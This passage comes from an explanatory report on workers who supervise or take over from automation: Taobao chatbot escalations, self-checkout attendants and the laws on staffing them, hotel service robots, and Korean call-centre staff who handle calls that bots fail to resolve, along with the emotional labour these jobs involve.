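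The overseer had nothing to correct in these chats. The chatbot followed the procedure, neither algorithm raised an alert, and the customer left. An overseer who looks for errors will miss this kind of dissatisfaction, even though it lowered ratings more than all the takeovers combined. The time savings also came from these chats, since every kind of takeover made chats longer than if a person had handled them from the start.

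### What workers did after taking over

Wang and colleagues also looked at how hard workers tried after taking over. They counted messages and rounds (exchanges between the customer and whoever was serving them). They also had a language model score the worker's part of each conversation from 1 to 3 on empathy, information seeking and the quality of solutions. The model also recorded whether the worker was proactive, for example by explaining or following up without being asked.

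| Average after the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Human-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before each reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Rounds handled by the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Empathy | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Information seeking | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Solutions | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
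| Chats with a proactive worker | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The researchers interpret these figures as a sign that workers put less effort into emotional escalations. Workers wrote less, took less initiative and replied more slowly. Since they were not writing more, the researchers took the slower replies as a sign of disengagement rather than careful thought.

Most of the differences are small. Workers sent about one fewer message and took one second longer to reply. The largest difference was in proactivity, at about 13 percentage points.

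More than nine tenths of the gap in the worker's share of the rounds arose because emotional escalations came later in the chat. Judging from the averages, the chatbot had handled roughly 7 rounds before an emotional escalation and 3 before a technical one. If workers had handled as many rounds in emotional escalations as in technical ones, their share in emotional escalations would still have been only about 45%. The part of the gap caused by late transfer is not evidence of how much effort workers made.

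Other measures may have a similar problem. A worker who takes over after seven rounds can read the order number and the customer's account of the problem in the chat, so the worker may need to seek less information. An angry customer may leave early, which reduces the number of messages. The researchers told the language model to give very short chats lower scores if they contained too little evidence of the worker's behaviour, so a customer who left after two messages could lower the worker's score.

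The scoring seems reliable. Two research assistants scored 500 chats for each measure, and the model agreed with their consensus on 95% of the empathy scores. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which tested an AI system that questions customers and routes their cases, found only about 60% agreement between automated and human ratings of qualities such as empathy and frustration. But Wang and colleagues' research assistants used the same instructions and examples as the model, so their agreement shows that the model applied the instructions consistently. The instructions may still penalise a worker for a short conversation.

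Slow replies are also poor evidence of disengagement. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment in which workers received suggested replies from AI. When a person answered very quickly after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and longer delays improved their mood. A one-second difference probably had little effect on Taobao's customers.

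Empathy was about the same in all three kinds of takeover, at around 1.7, which is between what the researchers called a mechanical response and a general or templated one. Workers stayed as polite as their job required even when they offered less practical help. This may have been surface acting, but what workers felt can't be determined from a transcript. The researchers also didn't measure whether the takeovers left workers upset or exhausted.

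### Learned helplessness

Wang and colleagues think workers tried less because they believed the customer was already lost. They connect this to learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow when animals or people learn that nothing they do affects what happens to them.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the experiments behind the idea, which Seligman and Maier conducted in the 1960s. One group of dogs could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received exactly the same shocks as a partner in the first group but could not stop them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks and those that had received none learned to do this, but the dogs that had had no control did not.

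The theory has a precise definition of control. An outcome is outside someone's control if it is equally likely whatever they do:

*P*(outcome | action) = *P*(outcome | no action)

On Taobao, this would mean that an angry customer was just as likely to be satisfied whether or not the worker made an effort. Nobody knows whether that was true, because the experiment did not vary workers' effort. It also had no equivalent of the paired dogs. Isolating the effect of control would require comparing workers who faced equally angry customers but differed in whether they could help them.

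The workers had little time to learn helplessness from the chatbot's failures. There were 972 emotional escalations before matching, or about three per supervising worker over 17 days. They could have learned it from angry customers they had met before the experiment. But the dogs' passivity carried over to a new situation, while the workers' ratings improved in the chats they handled from the start, so their lack of effort, if it was real, was confined to a particular kind of chat.

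That looks more like a judgement about where effort would be useful. Lu told Tuck School of Business that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. If they are right, a worker with three open chats may do more good by concentrating on the other two. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes learned helplessness as involving a perception that effort is useless even though control might still be possible.

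Some complaints are beyond a chat worker's control. In the experiment the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes, AI suggestions helped workers answer repeat complaints quickly, but customers' mood barely improved. Many of those complaints came from recurring problems, such as faulty deliveries, that no reply could fix. If Taobao's emotional escalations included many such cases, telling workers to try harder would achieve little compared with giving them the power to fix the problem.

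The original theory has also changed. Baratta and colleagues now argue from research on rats that prolonged unpleasant events produce passivity by themselves, and that what an animal learns is control, which prevents the passivity. Applied loosely to chat workers, this would mean that they need experience of successfully calming angry customers, and that going without it could be enough to make them give up. Tail shocks are very different from refund disputes, though, and the Taobao data fit both versions about equally well.

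Wang and colleagues say only that their results are "consistent with" the theory, which is fair. The results are also consistent with workers sensibly rationing their effort, and with there being little left to do in the conversations by the time the worker joined.

### Selection and timing

Alibaba randomly assigned workers to supervise the chatbot, but customer anger was not randomly assigned, so the comparisons between kinds of escalation depend on how well the researchers matched the chats.

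They matched them on twelve variables:

- **The worker:** length of service, and averages before the experiment for chat duration, number of rounds, share of problems resolved, customer rating and workload.
- **The customer:** VIP status, years on the platform and number of earlier chats in 2024.
- **The chat:** the type of problem, and how negative and how urgent the customer's first message was.

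The customers' first messages support the researchers' account. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), customers whose chats later became emotional escalations started at an average of 1.73, slightly calmer than the 1.84 for technical escalations. So most of these customers did not arrive angry, and something in the conversation made them angry.

But a calm first message doesn't show how patient a customer is, how much money is at stake or whether the rules allow what they want. Customers entered the emotional escalation group only after becoming frustrated, whereas their matches in the control group had just started with similar messages, and many of them probably stayed calm throughout. Some of the customers who lost patience with the chatbot would also have lost patience with a person. The 0.928-point fall therefore reflects both the harm done by the chatbot and a person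 taking over late, and differences between the customers that existed before the chat began.

For chats that nobody took over, the bias probably runs the other way. These chats had gone smoothly enough to avoid every trigger for escalation, while their matches included customers who would have become difficult with anyone. If so, the true loss in those chats was more than 0.858 rating points, and they accounted for more than two thirds of the overall fall.

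Workers also chose which chats to take over early. Wang and colleagues worried that they might pick the hardest ones, which would make human intervention look worse than it was. Workers might also have picked chats they thought they could save, or stepped in when they had spare time, and either would make early intervention look better than it was.

The researchers recommend early intervention because emotional escalations came late and did worst, while the other two kinds came early and did better. This is plausible, but nearly all the angry chats were late, so the effects of timing and anger are hard to separate. The evidence is also stronger for repeat contacts than for ratings. Relative to their matches, human-initiated escalations had a repeat contact rate 9.2 percentage points lower than emotional ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their ratings were about 0.4 points better,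 but so few chats were rated that this difference could be due to chance.

Alibaba could get a clearer answer by randomly varying how much frustration the algorithm must detect before it transfers a chat. A lower threshold would bring workers in sooner but would interrupt them needlessly more often. A needless transfer takes a worker a few minutes and may even please the customer, but failing to transfer a chat that needs it can lose the customer. That suggests a fairly low threshold, provided that workers have time for the extra chats.

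### Why the other chats improved

AI-ineligible chats improved even though the chatbot never took part in them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to workers' attention. With the chatbot handling some customers, supervising workers switched away from their other chats less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each, a reduction of nearly 3%.

That is roughly what one would expect from the amount of work the chatbot took over. It finished 35% of the supervised chats and handled part of the rest, for a total of about 60% of the rounds in those chats. Only 5.8% of chats were eligible, so the chatbot relieved workers of about 3.5% of their conversation, assuming eligible chats were about as long as others.

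It is less clear why 6 seconds of extra attention would raise ratings by 0.091 points. Those seconds might matter if a worker used them at a critical moment. The effect may also be smaller than 0.091, since it was 0.058 in the analysis by the hour.

Pay may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a bonus for service quality only in connection with AI-ineligible chats. If supervised chats earned no such bonus, workers had a financial reason to neglect them in favour of chats that did. Supervising workers could also leave a customer with the chatbot, whereas a worker in the control group who ignored an AI-eligible customer left that customer without an answer.

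The bonus existed before the experiment and applied to both groups, so it could not by itself have caused the difference between them. It would have mattered only in combination with the chatbot, which let supervising workers save effort on some chats. The attention and bonus explanations both predict that workers would stay with their ineligible chats for longer, so the switching data can't distinguish between them.

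After taking over a chat of any kind, workers took about 19 to 21 seconds to reply on average, compared with 15 seconds across all chats. They may have needed the time to read what the chatbot had written, but the delays could also be another sign that they put the chats that earned a bonus first.

The bonus can't explain everything. If workers had neglected chats without one, technical escalations should have suffered too, but their ratings matched the control group's. It also doesn't explain why workers were less proactive in emotional escalations than in technical ones, unless pay differed between the two. A trial that paid the same bonus for both kinds of chat would show how much of the improvement came from freed attention, and might also show that some of the apparent helplessness was a response to pay.

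### Evidence from later systems

The chatbot in the experiment dates from the summer of 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. Alibaba gave it a narrow set of chats, and it finished only about a third of them without help. Those were around 2% of all the chats the supervising workers were responsible for.

Businesses now give AI far more of the work. 楼 (2026), in *今年双11“含AI量”很高*, quotes Li Qin, who runs more than 20 online shops and used to employ customer service staff in two shifts until midnight. Li estimates that AI has cut the number of people needed by at least 80%. This is one seller's estimate and doesn't cover what customers thought of the change, but a system that finished 2% of chats could not have reduced staffing that much.

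AI systems can also settle more kinds of problem themselves. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, reports a randomised experiment with nearly one million customers of a large online platform. An AI system examined the evidence in return requests and offered some customers a partial refund while letting them keep the goods. Refund payments went up, but processing costs fell and customers bought more afterwards, so the platform made more money. Some customers showed signs of exploiting the system. An offer of money may prevent some of the anger that a scripted apology provokes, so the experiment is relevant to the Taobao results even though it did not involve people taking over from the AI.

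Better models should reduce technical escalations most directly, because these occurred when the chatbot couldn't handle a request. They might also prevent many emotional escalations, if customers became frustrated because the chatbot had spent seven rounds failing to help. The remaining emotional escalations would be harder on average, such as those involving customers who are angry about a decision the company won't change. Overseers could then take over fewer conversations, but a larger share of those would be unpleasant.

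Recent models still misjudge when to involve a person. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models with simulated customers of different temperaments. When the models could pass a case to a person, they did so in 31.2% of conversations with a customer who kept talking after the model had made its decision, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Of those 179 transfers, 152 were the wrong way to end the conversation. In one case, 3 of the 20 models answered the customer's question and closed the case as the company's policy required, while the other 17 passed it to a manager.

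These mistakes are the reverse of the late transfers on Taobao. The system had already made the right decision, so the worker who takes over only has to explain it again to a customer who doesn't want to accept it. This takes patience more than expertise. But the customers were simulated, so the results can't show how annoyed real people would have been by the time a worker joined the chat.

It is also uncertain whether customers would still mark down a chatbot that solved their problem. A trial at the University of Hong Kong may help to answer this. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026) describes a plan to have students play customers in 1,228 enquiries without knowing whether a person or an AI system is answering. If the AI system does as well as people, the low ratings on Taobao may have been due more to the older chatbot's writing, or to customers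 realising that it was a chatbot, than to any lasting weakness of AI in customer service. But the students are paid to ask about orders and have not lost any money on them, so the trial is unlikely to show what happens when a worker takes over from a chatbot that has angered a customer.

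## Attendants at self-checkouts and beside service robots

Shoppers at a self-checkout scan, bag and pay for their own goods, while an attendant watches several machines and helps when something goes wrong. The job resembles that of a Taobao worker who supervises a chatbot, except that the attendant deals with customers in person.

*Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) examines how self-checkouts have changed cashiers' work. The title refers to technology that passes a task to an unpaid, untrained customer instead of doing it. The researchers interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states, all of whom had worked at both self-checkouts and ordinary tills in the same shop. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum called "retailhell", where unhappy workers are probably overrepresented, and the other 12 through a Facebook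 advertisement. They noticed no meaningful difference between the groups. Only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers, so the study provides little evidence about people who quit or lost their jobs. The researchers did not interview customers.

### An attendant's shift

Two attendants described looking after four machines each, and another worker said one person watched six or seven shoppers. In quiet periods, attendants tidied displays, checked the receipt paper or, if no manager was around, played games on their phones. In a rush, they had to deal with several machines at once. They checked the ages of people buying alcohol, removed items that shoppers had scanned by mistake, applied discounts, cleared alerts and watched for unscanned goods. One cashier described running between machines while managers wanted the queue to move faster.

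By Baum and Laux's test, an attendant is in the loop for an age check, because the sale stops until an employee approves it. The attendant is on the loop for an unscanned item, because the item leaves the shop unless somebody notices. The two duties conflict, because an attendant checking one customer's identity card can't watch the other customers.

Some thieves deliberately distract the attendant. A grocery cashier told Moradi and colleagues that one person would set off an alert to draw the attendant away from an accomplice at another machine. The error-correction model doesn't account for such behaviour. Unlike a tumour on a radiologist's scan, a shopper can choose the moment when an error is least likely to be caught.

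### What a false alarm does

Many self-checkouts weigh whatever the shopper puts in the bagging area and compare it with the item scanned. If the weights don't match, the machine may pause and alert the attendant. The cause may be theft, a shopper's mistake or a sensor error. One attendant said that a customer could upset the whole transaction just by moving something.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. In an invented example, 10 in every 1,000 transactions include an unpaid item, and the sensor stops 8 of these along with 5% of the other 990. It produces about 58 alerts, and about 50 of them concern shoppers who scanned everything. False alarms will be in the majority whenever unpaid items are rare and the sensor is not very precise.

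By the error formula, an attendant who clears all 50 false alarms has made no mistakes, but 50 honest shoppers have had to wait while an employee checked their goods, and some will have felt accused. Although the machine raised the alarm, the attendant has to look in the bag and is the person the shopper can shout at. The attendant also has to dismiss the false alarm in front of the shopper, whereas a radiologist in breast screening can dismiss one without the woman ever hearing of it.

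Even helping a shopper can turn into a confrontation over unpaid items. One attendant went to remove organic lemons that a shopper had rung up instead of ordinary ones, and noticed two unpaid items in the bag. When she asked whether the shopper wanted to pay for them, the shopper swore at her. The same day, she asked two women about meat left at the bottom of their cart, and they demanded to know why she was watching them.

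Attendants can often do little about a theft they have seen. Shops tended to advise them to report suspected thieves rather than intervene, partly because a thief might be armed, and most attendants had received little training in preventing theft. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these attendants may have epistemic access to the problem but little causal power over it.

### Blaming the machine

Self-checkout attendants have to be suspicious of customers while seeming friendly to them, unlike Hochschild's flight attendants, who had to put passengers at ease, or her bill collectors, who had to alarm debtors. One attendant said that watching people until they left felt "stalky", and another, who didn't like expecting people to steal, moved to the deli counter.

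Moradi and colleagues describe two ways workers managed the conflict. In one, which they call scapegoating, the attendant blames the machine for an alert, whatever caused it. One worker would say "you know how computers are". Staff at a health-food shop ran after people who left without paying and told them their card hadn't gone through, so anyone who had meant to steal could come back and pay without admitting it.

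The other technique is hyperservicing, in which a worker watches a suspect by being extremely helpful. Staff at one shop asked suspected thieves what they were building and whether they had found everything, a method one employee called "customer servicing them to death". He said staff had recovered several carts of expensive goods this way, though he was assuming that the people who abandoned the carts had meant to steal.

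When attendants scapegoat the machine, they reverse a familiar problem with oversight, in which people take the blame for a machine's failure. Scapegoating works because people know that self-checkouts make mistakes. Moradi and colleagues therefore suggest that more accurate machines could make some encounters worse, since attendants could no longer plausibly blame the computer.

In the earlier example, if engineers cut the sensor's false alarms from 5% of correctly scanned transactions to 0.5%, the 58 alerts would fall to about 13, of which 8 would be correct. About 45 fewer honest shoppers would be stopped. The attendant would still meet the 8 shoppers with unpaid items, but would have a weaker excuse for checking their bags. The change seems worthwhile unless that excuse was preventing serious violence.

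### Workers who prefer the machines

Some of the cashiers liked self-checkout duty. One enjoyed alternating between rushes and lulls, and a few preferred standing by until somebody needed help. At ordinary tills, managers timed cashiers and the next customer grew impatient. One big-box cashier felt less pressure at self-checkout. But most staff at the health-food shop reportedly preferred an ordinary till because they found self-checkout boring.

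Self-checkout also changed the work at ordinary tills, because shoppers with a few items used the machines and left cashiers with the large, heavy orders. Radiologists would similarly be left with the harder mammograms if the easy ones were removed, but cashiers also have more to lift.

Technology can remove the confrontation altogether if the person checking purchases never meets the shopper. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to charge people for what they take. According to a press report that Moradi and colleagues cite, about 1,000 workers in India manually reviewed some 70% of its transactions in 2022. Amazon denied this and said the workers were labelling data to improve the system.

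### Abuse, theft and retailers' second thoughts

Abuse of shop workers appears to have become more common since these interviews. Retail Times' *Over half of shop workers now abused or attacked every week* (2026) reports figures from the Retail Trust, a British charity, whose weekly figure two years earlier was 33%. In a survey covered by Fortune's *Nearly half of retail workers say they were abused by customers* (2026), 34% of respondents had been verbally abused in the past year and more than a fifth had skipped shifts to stay safe. Many thought their employer cared more about protecting stock than staff.

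The same group of workers can't have a weekly rate above half and a yearly rate below half, so the surveys probably differed in whom they asked and what they counted as abuse. Neither figure is specific to self-checkout attendants. In a more directly relevant survey by Eom and Schneider, cited by Moradi and colleagues, workers in shops with self-checkouts reported more rudeness from customers than workers in shops without them. But shops with self-checkouts may also be larger and busier, which could explain the difference. Telephone agents are also shouted at, but attendants are physically close to the customers who shout at them.

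The evidence on theft is just as hard to interpret. Supporters of tighter rules in Long Beach, California, cited a survey of 93 retailers in which self-checkouts accounted for 20% to 25% of losses. By one industry measure, self-checkouts handled 29% of US grocery transactions. The two figures come from different samples, and shops also lose goods that never reach a till, so the comparison doesn't show whether self-checkouts cause more than their share of theft.

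Only about a third of retailers in an annual industry survey planned to invest in self-checkout machines in 2026, far fewer than in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). Where self-checkout is available, more than half of transactions still go through it, according to Broderick's *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* (2026).

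### Laws on staffing

In August 2025, Long Beach became the first US city to limit how many self-checkouts one employee may supervise. Its ordinance allows three and took effect that September. LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation* reports that the larger food shops and drugstores the ordinance covers must also open a staffed till before any self-checkout, limit self-checkout purchases to 15 items, and keep locked goods and anything that requires identification out of self-checkout. UFCW Local 324, the grocery workers' union that sponsored the ordinance, says the supervising employee must be dedicated to the machines.

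The union argued that workers had been watching as many as five or six machines, which encouraged theft and left customers without help. Fan-out, the measure used for warehouse robots, can help explain why the number of machines matters. If a machine runs for four minutes between problems and each problem takes a minute to fix, the theoretical limit is (4 + 1)/1, or five machines per attendant. Six machines would require 72 minutes of help an hour, which one person can't give. Three would require 36 minutes, leaving 24 for watching.

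A ratio of machines to attendants chosen for helping customers may still be too high for preventing theft. A shopper whose machine has frozen can wait a minute, but an attendant who looks up a minute late may miss an unscanned item. Even an attendant with only three machines leaves two unwatched while helping at the third.

The city manager told the council in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025) that the city had little evidence that theft at self-checkouts was a growing local problem. Crime reports did not record whether a theft involved a self-checkout. Reported shoplifting roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, then fell 8% by early 2025. The original proposal had been stricter, with one employee for every two machines.

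Retailers objected to the cost and to the theft argument. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association told LAist that most employers discourage staff from intervening in thefts, so extra employees would not stop them. This agrees with what the cashiers told Moradi and colleagues. Extra staff could still deter theft, because shoppers may be less willing to leave an item unscanned with an employee nearby. California Employment Law Report (2025) complained that the city was "effectively regulating automation out of existence". Penalties start at $100 per employee per day and can reach $1,000.

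That prediction was largely right for the affected shops. The Long Beach Post reported in August 2026 that, in a city survey of 13 managers and company representatives, 10 said they had closed their self-checkouts completely and the rest had restricted them. Retailers described longer queues and confusion over how to count loose produce towards the 15-item limit. The ban on locked goods was meant to keep them away from the machines, but more staff had to come over to sort out what was allowed.

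Labour groups told the city that the law had lightened workloads, improved service and made shops safer. Lighter workloads are plausible even where the machines closed, because small orders would return to the ordinary tills and several shops reported having more staff around the checkouts. But retailers and unions both had a stake in the answers, and the published account gives no figures for theft or injuries. The survey is also little help in judging whether three machines per attendant is a good number, since most of the shops chose to have no machines.

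Rhode Island's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, requires grocery shops to run one staffed till for every three self-checkouts, except early in the morning, late in the evening and in emergencies. A shop with six self-checkouts must therefore staff two ordinary tills. The law doesn't limit how many self-checkouts one attendant may watch, but it forbids employers to give that attendant any other duty at the same time. Valarie Lawson, the state's Senate president, had complained of workers covering the machines "on top of all their other job duties", according to Legal Newsline.

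Rules on staffing ordinary tills are easily confused with rules on staffing self-checkout machines. Rosenquist and Stilley report in *From Long Beach to Providence* that Costa Mesa, another Californian city, also adopted a limit of three machines per employee. The City of Costa Mesa's own summary of the law, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*, lists no such limit and mentions only a requirement to staff one ordinary till. Hughes (2026) reports in *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts* that a San Francisco proposal would require one cashier for every three machines. Extra cashiers relieve the attendant only if enough shoppers use the ordinary tills instead of the machines.

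### Working beside service robots

Hotels and restaurants use robots to carry food, clear dishes and greet guests. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on such robots had neglected the employees who work alongside them. *Rethinking Emotional Labour in Hospitality* (2026) studied 410 hotel employees' contact with robots and customers. Those who worked more with robots reported less surface acting (faking the feelings their job required) and more deep acting (trying to feel them). Those with more customer contact also reported more deep acting. But when employees dealt with both, contact with robots weakened the link between customer contact and deep acting, and was associated with more surface acting.

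The result for deep acting can be written as a simple model, in which *C* is contact with customers and *R* is work with robots:

deep acting = *a* + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*R* − *b*₃*CR*

All three *b* terms are positive. An extra unit of customer contact goes with *b*₁ − *b*₃*R* more deep acting, so the increase is smaller for employees who work more with robots. For surface acting, the signs on the robot terms are reversed, so employees who work with robots may have to pretend less when away from customers but more when in front of them.

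A survey can detect such a pattern across hundreds of people, but it can't by itself show that the robots caused it. Hotels that buy robots may train their staff differently, and cheerful employees may be more willing to work with the machines. The answers also depend on how well people can judge whether they are faking a feeling.

A case study of a Swedish amusement park suggests how the pattern might arise. The park and its hotel used eight robots, some to bring food to tables and others to take dirty dishes to the kitchen. Staff gave the robots names and told guests that a robot on its charger was "not feeling well today". One waiter told children that a little cat lived inside the robot and controlled it. Managers had not told staff to do this, though the park expected them to spread joy.

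The robots made some encounters easier. They saved staff from carrying heavy dishes, put guests in a good mood and gave waiters something to talk about. One waiter wished a robot could greet guests too. But when a robot stopped in the wrong place or spun around, staff had to hide their irritation, clear up anything that fell and keep up the pretence that it was alive. During school holidays, excited children ran in front of the robots, and staff had to move the children aside politely when the staff were busiest.

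The researchers interviewed only eight people, two of them managers, and watched the restaurants for about four hours. The park did not let them collect data in busy periods, so they learned about those only from interviews. A single case can show how a robot adds to or reduces emotional labour, but not how often either happens. An amusement park is also an unusual workplace, and a hotel that uses robots only to deliver towels might not expect its staff to perform alongside them.

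The interviews also showed that waiters made fewer trips to the kitchen because the robots carried the dishes. This left them fewer chances to stop performing for a moment and talk to colleagues, a loss that the hotel survey's measures of acting would not directly capture. It mattered most to the person in the café, who often worked alone.

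## Call-centre workers who take over from bots

When a bot fails to resolve a call, the person who takes over has to deal with the caller's mood as well as the original problem. South Korean banks, card companies, insurers and public agencies began giving customer enquiries to AI systems around 2024. Korean journalists have since interviewed workers who take the calls these systems can't finish.

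### What happens before the worker can help

The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* describes a reporter's test call to a securities firm. The reporter pressed 0 for a person, was told the lines were busy and reached a voice bot. When the reporter asked for a balance certificate, the bot offered to check the account balance. When the reporter asked for a human, the bot repeated its opening question until the line went dead, eight minutes into the call.

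Some callers give up before reaching a person. A 26-year-old teacher who wanted to compare loans hung up on a card company's bot and took a small emergency loan at a higher interest rate. She thought she would have snapped at a person if one had answered. Other callers say they have lost a card because those calls connect quickly, then ask about something else. One worker has noticed a sharp rise in lost-card reports since the company introduced the AI, so its records of why people call may now be inaccurate.

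A caller who gets past the bot may first want proof that the worker is human. One man asked a card company worker, "Are you actually a human?" and accused her of collecting easy money while machines did the work. She estimates that a quarter of her calls now begin with complaints about the AI.

Next, the worker has to find out what the caller wants. Nam Mi-kyung, who works at the National Tax Service, told the newspaper that she often can't tell from the conversation history what the caller and the AI discussed. She has to ask why they called, and they get angrier because they have to explain everything again. Unlike a Taobao worker, who could read the chat before replying, a worker on the phone has to read while listening to the caller.

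A good written record can help. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre who had live transcripts of their own calls. The workers relied on the transcripts for addresses and numbers that callers gave too quickly. One whose headset failed kept a call going by reading the caller's words on the screen. But on a heated call of more than half an hour, the system might stop transcribing after the first 10 or 15 minutes.

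Noticing faults is one of the overseer's main tasks in the error-correction model, but in call centres the caller does it, often complaining loudly. The worker then has to diagnose a failure in a system they may know little about. Kim Hyun-ju, who has 20 years' experience at KB Kookmin Bank's call centre, learned that the bank had a voice bot only after callers kept asking whether she was one. She rang her own call centre and reached the bot, which had by then been running for nearly a year.

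### How much more often callers are angry

The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026) reports a survey by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions in which 60.8% of call-centre workers said their conditions had worsened after the arrival of AI and other digital technology. It also includes an estimate from Kim Ji-hyun, the pseudonym of a bank worker with eight years' experience, that customers express irritation about three times as often as they did before call centres began using AI. This estimate is one person's impression and carries less weight than the survey result.

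According to *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026), the institute questioned 168 workers between September and November 2025. Some worked in call centres without AI, so they had no change to report. The percentages suggest that there were 38 of these workers. No whole number of people out of 168 gives 60.8%, but 79 out of 130 does, and the survey's other results about the effects of AI also fit a group of 130. The 23.7% who expected AI to improve their conditions would then be 9 of the remaining 38.

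A random sample of 130 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The survey may be less accurate than that, because unhappy workers may be more willing to answer a union's questions. Even so, if 130 is the right base, most of the respondents whose call centres used AI thought their conditions had got worse.

The same survey put the average number of complaints at 8.55 a day before AI and 10.08 afterwards, a rise of 18%. The institute asked everyone in one autumn, so the earlier number presumably came from memory. An 18% rise is much smaller than a threefold one, but workers also take fewer calls than they used to. A Hana Bank worker said her daily total had fallen from about 200 calls to between 120 and 130. At the survey's averages, complaints would have come up in 4.3% of her calls before AI and 8.1% afterwards, nearly double the rate. Kim Ji-hyun may also have been counting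 irritation too mild to be a complaint.

Part of such an increase can happen even if no more callers are angry. If a bot resolves 75 calm calls out of 200 and passes on the rest, angry callers make up a larger share of the calls that reach workers. But this alone wouldn't increase the number of angry callers each worker talks to in a day. That number rises only if bots make more people angry or employers divide the same angry callers among fewer workers.

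In the institute's separate survey of 706 people who had used call-centre AI, 54.2% were dissatisfied and 18% were satisfied. Somewhat more people said the AI had not helped with their problem (40.8%) than said it had (35%).

### Patchwork labour

Kim Ae-ra, a researcher at the Korean Women's Development Institute, uses the term "patchwork labor" for the work AI leaves to people. In her account, quoted by The Korea Times, AI breaks a job into smaller tasks and does the ones it can, and people have to piece together the rest. The remaining work is emotional and complex, and people get it "in a more concentrated form". For example, a care system can check whether a patient has taken a pill, but a person still has to comfort the patient.

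This concept doesn't measure how much extra work there is. It resembles Bainbridge's 1983 observation that designers leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Kim Ae-ra adds that the remaining work may consist largely of dealing with other people's distress, and that women will do most of it. A 2021 survey by the Seoul Foundation of Women and Family found that women made up 83.4% of call-centre workers, according to The Korea Times.

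The Hana Bank worker's experience fits the concept. She said her remaining calls were much harder and lasted two to three times as long. That is probably an overestimate, because a fall from 200 calls a day to 125 would make the average call at most 1.6 times as long if she spent the whole day on the phone in both periods. But the union institute also found that calls had become fewer and longer. The worker complained that managers see only the number of calls per worker, conclude there is less to do and cut staff.

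Employers describe staffing differently. *AI가 고객센터 상담원 일자리 뺏을 줄 알았는데* (백, 2026) reports a poll by the Korean firm Remember & Company, which found that 18% of companies using AI in customer service had cut staff, 29% had added staff and 45% had moved people to other work. Edaily's *AI가 고객센터 대체?* (2026) adds that half of customers still asked for a human after companies introduced AI. This suggests that companies still need people, but a company can hire more staff and still give each of them worse calls.

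Bots also create new calls. Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs* describes a Korean car insurer whose bot rings customers about three times to check the details of an accident. Customers who miss those calls ring the main number, and a worker has to explain why the bot called.

Since November 2026, some of the callers have been bots. Kim Ji-hyun says that calls from customers' AI assistants rose within two weeks from about one a week to two or three a day. One assistant offered to verify its user's identity. When Kim explained at length why it couldn't, it asked her to ring the user, and she left her queue of calls to do so. Dealing with an assistant takes patience, but it isn't emotional labour in Hochschild's sense, because the worker doesn't have to influence anyone's feelings until the user picks up.

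### Measuring emotional load

Emotional load is the extra work that customers' emotions create for the person serving them. Complaint counts measure it crudely, since one sarcastic remark and ten minutes of shouting may each count as one complaint.

In text chats, researchers can use software to rate the emotion in each customer message and then time the worker's reply. A simple model would be

reply time = *a* + *b* × negative emotion + *c* × message length + *d* × number of open chats

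Here *b* is the extra reply time that goes with each additional unit of negative emotion. The other terms matter because angry customers may write longer messages, and workers with several chats open reply more slowly to everyone. The model should also compare each reply with others from the same worker, since some people are slower. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) found that workers took longer to reply when customers expressed negative emotions.

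A slow reply can also make a customer angry, so researchers have to measure the customer's emotion before the reply and allow for how long the customer had already been waiting. Even then, reply time is only an indirect measure. The worker might spend the extra seconds choosing tactful words, calming down or answering another chat. A practised worker may also answer abuse promptly and feel the strain only at home.

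Emotion is harder to measure on the phone. The Chinese power company's software labelled callers' emotions, but one worker told Qin and colleagues that it judged by volume and often mistook a normal speaking voice for a bad attitude. Most of the workers ignored the labels because they could hear how a caller felt, though the researchers had no usage logs to confirm this. If the worker was right about volume, a graph of emotional load from that software would partly reflect how loudly callers spoke.

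### Surface acting and exhaustion

Strain depends on how workers keep their voices calm as well as on how angry the callers are. Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) combined 95 studies in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor*. Surface acting (faking the required emotion) and the conflict between what workers felt and what the job required them to show correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of poor well-being such as exhaustion. Deep acting (trying to feel the required emotion) correlated only weakly with these signs and was associated with higher customer satisfaction.

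A correlation of 0.39 means that one measure accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other, and 0.48 means about 23%. Those links are substantial, but most of the variation in well-being is related to other factors. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because exhausted people may fake feelings when they find it harder to summon real ones.

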